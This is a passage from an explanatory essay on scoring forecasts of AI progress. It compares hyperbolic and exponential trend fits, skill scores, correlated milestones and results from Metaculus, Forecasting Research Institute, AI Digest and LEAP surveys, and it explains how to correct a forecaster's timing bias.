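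### Scoring the curve before its date

It is better to score a hyperbolic forecast before $T$, the date at which the curve goes to infinity, because the formula predicts a value for every earlier date. A scorer can fit a hyperbola and an exponential to the same data, leave both unchanged, and compare them on later measurements. Each curve needs a probability distribution around its predictions so that the scorer can use the log score or CRPS.

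Hyperbolic and exponential curves must be fitted in the same way for a fair comparison. In 2025, an analyst fitted a hyperbola to METR's task lengths and an exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the task lengths. The hyperbola seemed to fit much better and gave dates between November 2025 and November 2026, depending on how steep the analyst made it. When both curves were fitted in the same way, the exponential fit better. Logarithms are the better choice here because without them the fit depends almost entirely on the last few points.

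The scorer also has to wait until the curves differ by more than the measurement error. If they start with the same value and growth rate, the hyperbola is 10% above the exponential after nearly two fifths of the time to $T$, and about 20% above it after half. A measurement uncertainty of 20% can therefore make the curves indistinguishable for the first half of that time.

For task lengths, the first useful test may be the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* projects this between March 2028 and May 2029 with an exponential curve, and between March 2027 and October 2028 with a quadratic one. A date in 2027 would favour faster growth, and one in early 2029 would favour the exponential. A date between March and October 2028, when the ranges overlap, would do little to distinguish the two. METR would also need enough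 very long tasks to measure when AI reaches this length.

Another check is to refit the hyperbola every few years and see whether $T$ stays put. For a simple hyperbola, the growth rate is $1/(T-t)$, so anyone who knows the current growth rate $g$ can estimate

$$T=t+\frac{1}{g}.$$

If growth is really exponential, $g$ is constant and $T$ stays the same number of years away. At 3.5% a year, that is about 29 years, close to the thirty years in Platt's law. World population growth has slowed, so its $T$ has moved further away. In 1968, when the population was growing at 2.1% a year, the formula put $T$ in 2016. By 2020 the growth rate had halved, and the formula put $T$ around 2115.

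## Comparing forecasters and correcting for their bias

To be ranked fairly, forecasters should answer the same questions about the same dates with the same information. The last condition is the easiest to overlook.

For example, the publisher AI Digest asked people to forecast several AI benchmarks for the end of 2025, and 138 answered before OpenAI's o3 model appeared and 275 afterwards. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, from 2% to 24%, so the later group knew much more. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. But each came eighth in his own group, Vollmer among those who answered after o3 and Kokotajlo among those who answered before it.

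On sites where people can keep updating a forecast, scorers must choose which version to grade. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, because forecasts often move to 1% or 99% once the answer is obvious. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used the forecast at the moment the question closed. Prieto's method would usually give better scores, even on the same questions.

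### Skill scores

A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. A *skill score* allows for this by comparing the forecaster with a simple rule, called a baseline, that answers the same questions:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}.$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. This scale works for the Brier score and the CRPS because a perfect forecast scores zero under both. The log score for dates can go below zero, so it is better to take the difference between the forecaster's log score and the baseline's.

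Metaculus published the figures needed to calculate its skill on AI questions. Its baselines are 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the allowed range for numerical ones. The weighted forecast gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from the middle.

| Forecast | Score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, ordinary median | 0.207 | 0.25 | 17% |
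| Yes-or-no questions, weighted | 0.182 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Numerical questions, ordinary median | 0.096 | 0.172 | 44% |
| Numerical questions, weighted | 0.103 | 0.172 | 40% |

These baselines are easy to beat. Dillon's analysis includes 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date, and 11 of the developments did. The users' Brier score was 0.2027, a skill of 19% against the coin flip. But as with the 2016 survey, a constant guess is hard to beat. Anyone who gave every question the same probability, anywhere from 19% to 34%, would have scored better than the users.

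The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters with harder baselines in a tournament it held in 2022. The 169 participants were experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records, and they predicted AI, energy, weapons and other subjects. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. In 2017, Grace and colleagues had mentioned a similar result from politics when they asked why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee progress in AI.

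A forecast of "no change" can be misleadingly hard to beat, as N's run of correct yearly forecasts showed. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. If it comes in the fiftieth year, a forecaster who always said 2% has a total Brier penalty of 0.98, compared with 1 for a forecaster who always said zero. The Brier score barely separates the two, so a scorer should also use the log score for rare events.

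### How many tests are thirty milestones?

A long list of milestones looks like a lot of evidence, but one cause may drive most of them. If larger language models arrive sooner than expected, then essays, translation, coding and answering questions may all come early together. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts tell us as much about the average error as

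$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty milestones are worth about three independent tests. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves fewer than eight. Adding more milestones of the same kind hardly helps, since the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

In the 2022 repeat of the expert survey, for example, nine tasks came early and none late, but the dates Alexander lists show that few of these were separate surprises. Machines had already done three of the nine before the survey began: poker, sorting unfamiliar images into groups and writing simple Python code. ChatGPT alone then did five more. Alexander dates the ninth, the school essay, to 2023, when newer chatbots of the same kind came out.

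The three old tasks are poor evidence about foresight, because respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something machines could already do. Alexander points out that ChatGPT's five tasks don't have this problem, since no machine had done them yet. The researchers made a serious error in expecting those five to take so long, but it was mostly one error repeated across the tasks. If nine tasks were independent and each had an even chance of arriving earlier than forecast, all nine would be early one time in 512. If the old tasks count as one test and the chatbot tasks as another, the chance of both being early is one in four.

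Benchmarks overlap in the same way. Epoch AI notes that scores on maths and computer-use benchmarks correlate with scores on programming benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying level of capability.

### Forecasts since 2019

It is easier to judge whether forecasters consistently underestimate the pace of progress from several groups and years than from one survey. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school maths contests, to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Measured from the starting score of about 7%, the pace multiplier is 7.5 in percentage points, or 3.9 in log-odds.

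One model, Minerva, accounted for nearly all of the gain, and its developers released the result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had released it a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed to predict slightly too much progress. Their longer-range forecast would still have been too slow, because they expected only 52% by 2025, and AI had nearly reached that in 2022.

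The contest had three other benchmarks. Progress was also faster than forecast on the MMLU exam, and slightly faster on recognising actions in videos (75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%). It was slower than forecast on a test of whether programs could resist images altered to fool them (66.6% against 70.4%).

Some forecasters learned from this quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had a month longer to decide. Steinhardt had also warned publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give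 74.2%. Hypermind's site may have contributed to this error, since one participant recalled that it had limited how wide a forecast could be.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters were much slower on AI than the experts were. The institute reports how much probability each group had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
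| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given the Olympiad result nearly four times as much probability. The log scores (2.5 against 3.8) reflect this difference better than the Brier scores (0.84 against 0.95).

But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Superforecasters predicted less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. Across all the questions the two groups were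 about equally accurate, so underestimating AI progress doesn't seem to be part of a general tendency to underestimate change.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of that year, using METR's measure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The new result exceeded the public's forecast for December and, on a logarithmic scale, represented almost 90% of the growth that experts expected between the survey's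 opening and the end of the year.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, and that experts had done somewhat better but were still too slow. He dates the three-hour result to April, so some of the panel may have started from an outdated figure. His own forecasts, made as a LEAP member in August 2025, were faster than most but still too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. By the end of 2025, it had reached 40% on FrontierMath, which puts his timing ratio for that forecast below 0.3, and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

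Revenue also grew faster than the superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may prove too high. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts three as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

The largest apparent miss Todd describes can't be scored yet. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Todd thinks the claim is probably right but says formal validation could take years. He had forecast a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

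Todd found that the leaders of AI companies mostly forecast faster progress than occurred. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen, a timing ratio of between 1 and 3. But even people who follow the measurements closely have forecast progress that was too slow. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon for the year already looked clearly too low by early March.

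### The contrary evidence

Dillon's 2021 analysis suggests the opposite. On the 41 yes-or-no questions, the median Metaculus forecasts implied that about 17 developments would happen, but 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were correct and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would be only 2.48%.

Dillon warns that the questions probably weren't independent. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair would make the variance of the total five times as large ($1+40\times0.1$). The chance of 11 or fewer would then be roughly 18%, so he is right to call this weak evidence. The questions also ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, and a forecaster who expects too much over that period could still expect too little over a decade.

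Of the events whose dates Metaculus users were asked to predict, seven had happened, six of them earlier than predicted. To avoid the bias from counting only events that have happened, Dillon looked at all 41 date questions. Users had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Only two of those five had happened, though a third event may have deserved to count.

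The results of his 16 numerical questions suggest that the users were overconfident more than biased. Eight results were faster than forecast and eight were slower, but only two fell inside the middle half of the users' distributions, where about eight should have been. The even split is only a rough guide, because he had to decide which direction counted as "fast" and treated "faster" and "less safe" as the same thing.

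Prieto examined a later Metaculus tournament with prize money, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because users had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Prieto doubts that some of the questions are very informative about AI, such as those on the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the result may not hold for the years since.

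The AI Digest survey for 2025 is more recent. We can calculate pace multipliers from the median forecasts and results in Epoch AI's review, using the benchmark scores after o3 as the starting point.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
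| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The five benchmarks have a geometric mean of 1.08, so the forecasts were about right on average, though those for Cybench and SWE-bench missed in opposite directions. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the correct figure for the end of that year at $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. The forecasters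 also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did.

AI Digest found these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI suspects they expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. A typical AI researcher probably wouldn't have come as close. But within the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the questions than people who expected it later.

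A forecast can depend more on who makes it than on when they make it. These forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd, several months later and with more information, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, still higher than most of the LEAP panel. If both surveys counted scores the same way, the panel made the slower forecast despite having more information.

### Were the questions chosen after the surprise?

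Most of the evidence since 2019 comes from questions chosen in advance, not from reviews that start from a surprising result and so will find that forecasters failed to predict it. Steinhardt chose his benchmarks in 2021, the Forecasting Research Institute set its questions in 2022, and Todd entered his LEAP forecasts long before he reviewed them.

People can still reintroduce selection when they retell the results, by repeating only some of them. Steinhardt's contest is famous for MATH and MMLU, but hardly anyone mentions the image test, where forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. The institute's headline averages for AI, 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, cover four benchmarks, though the tournament also included questions about other signs of AI progress. Todd devotes a section to mathematics, written shortly after a claimed breakthrough, and uses one of the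 many tasks in a survey of researchers.

Choosing questions in advance doesn't remove every bias either. People write forecasting questions about a benchmark when it is new and AI does badly on it, and companies then compete to raise the score. This could explain why Prieto found that forecasters predicted progress that was too slow on benchmarks and too fast on most other things. If so, forecasters' underestimates on new benchmarks are only weak evidence that they will also underestimate how fast robots or employment will change.

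Unresolved questions are another problem. A man who wrote many overdue Metaculus questions told Dillon that he planned to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but he never did. That is nearly as many as the 41 yes-or-no questions in Dillon's analysis, and nobody knows how they would have resolved.

### Correcting the next date

If a forecaster really does have a lasting bias, their record can improve their next forecast. Suppose that four of their past forecasts have timing ratios of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25, and they now say that a task will take 20 years. The geometric mean is

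$$g=(0.4\times0.5\times0.8\times1.25)^{1/4}=0.2^{1/4}\approx0.67.$$

The typical event took two thirds of the predicted wait, so a full correction would turn 20 years into about 13. But part of any average over four cases is luck. A cautious scorer moves the correction some of the way back toward 1, which statisticians call *shrinking*. On the logarithmic scale,

$$\text{corrected wait}=\text{predicted wait}\times g^{\lambda},$$

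where $\lambda$ is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. Halfway, with $\lambda=0.5$, the factor is $\sqrt{0.67}$, or 0.82, and the 20-year wait becomes about 16.

The right amount of shrinking depends on how many cases there are. A standard choice is

$$\lambda=\frac{n}{n+k},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent cases. The constant $k$ is large if one forecaster's ratios vary a lot from case to case, and small if forecasters differ a lot in their lasting biases. (Precisely, it is the variance of the first divided by the variance of the second, both in logarithms.) Shrinking halfway with four cases means $k=4$. For the ratios in this example, that is right if lasting biases typically differ between forecasters by a factor of about 1.3. If sixteen independent cases gave the same average, $\lambda$ would be 0.8 and the corrected wait would be about 14.5 years.

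The scorer should multiply every time span in the forecast by the same factor, not only the median. A 10% chance within eight years, for example, becomes a 10% chance within about six and a half. The scorer should then widen the whole range somewhat, because the correction is uncertain too.

### When the correction makes things worse

With only four cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true average ratio in the example runs from about 0.3 to 1.5, which puts the corrected wait between 6 and 30 years. This forecaster may even be too fast on average. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would supply more cases, but a bias over six months may not carry over to twenty years.

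The problem is worse when the cases are related. The respondents in 2022 forecast waits of five, four, five, ten and nine years for five tasks that ChatGPT did three months later. The ratios of actual to forecast wait have a geometric mean of 0.04, so a full correction would turn a 20-year forecast into ten months. Counting the five tasks as one case, with $k=4$, would turn it into ten or eleven years. Even that correction is too large, because it uses only tasks that AI had already done.

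A correction also fails if the forecaster has already made it. After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt expected the MATH score to rise within a year from 50.3% to more than the 69.6% it actually reached. Multiplying his predicted gain by 7.5, the contest's earlier pace multiplier, would have given a score well over 100%. Applying the multiplier to log-odds avoids the impossible number but still gives at least 96%. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of growth in computing power was much too low, yet she came third of 421 people in the 2025 survey. Multiplying her new forecasts by her old error would probably have made them much less accurate.

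A group's earlier record can also lead a scorer to correct too little. The 2016 survey seemed to need little correction, so a scorer would have left the 2022 answers almost unchanged, though many of them predicted progress that was far too slow.

The last danger is a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the forecaster with the average ratio of 0.67 predicted dates that were too late because AI had been improving one and a half times as fast as they assumed. If progress slows to the assumed pace, their original forecast of 20 years will be right and the corrected forecast of 16 will be four years too short. If progress speeds up to twice the assumed pace, the task will take ten years and even the full correction will be too small.

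In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts predicted too little progress. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that. A scorer who now shortened all his predicted waits because of the FrontierMath miss would be correcting the same mistakes a second time.
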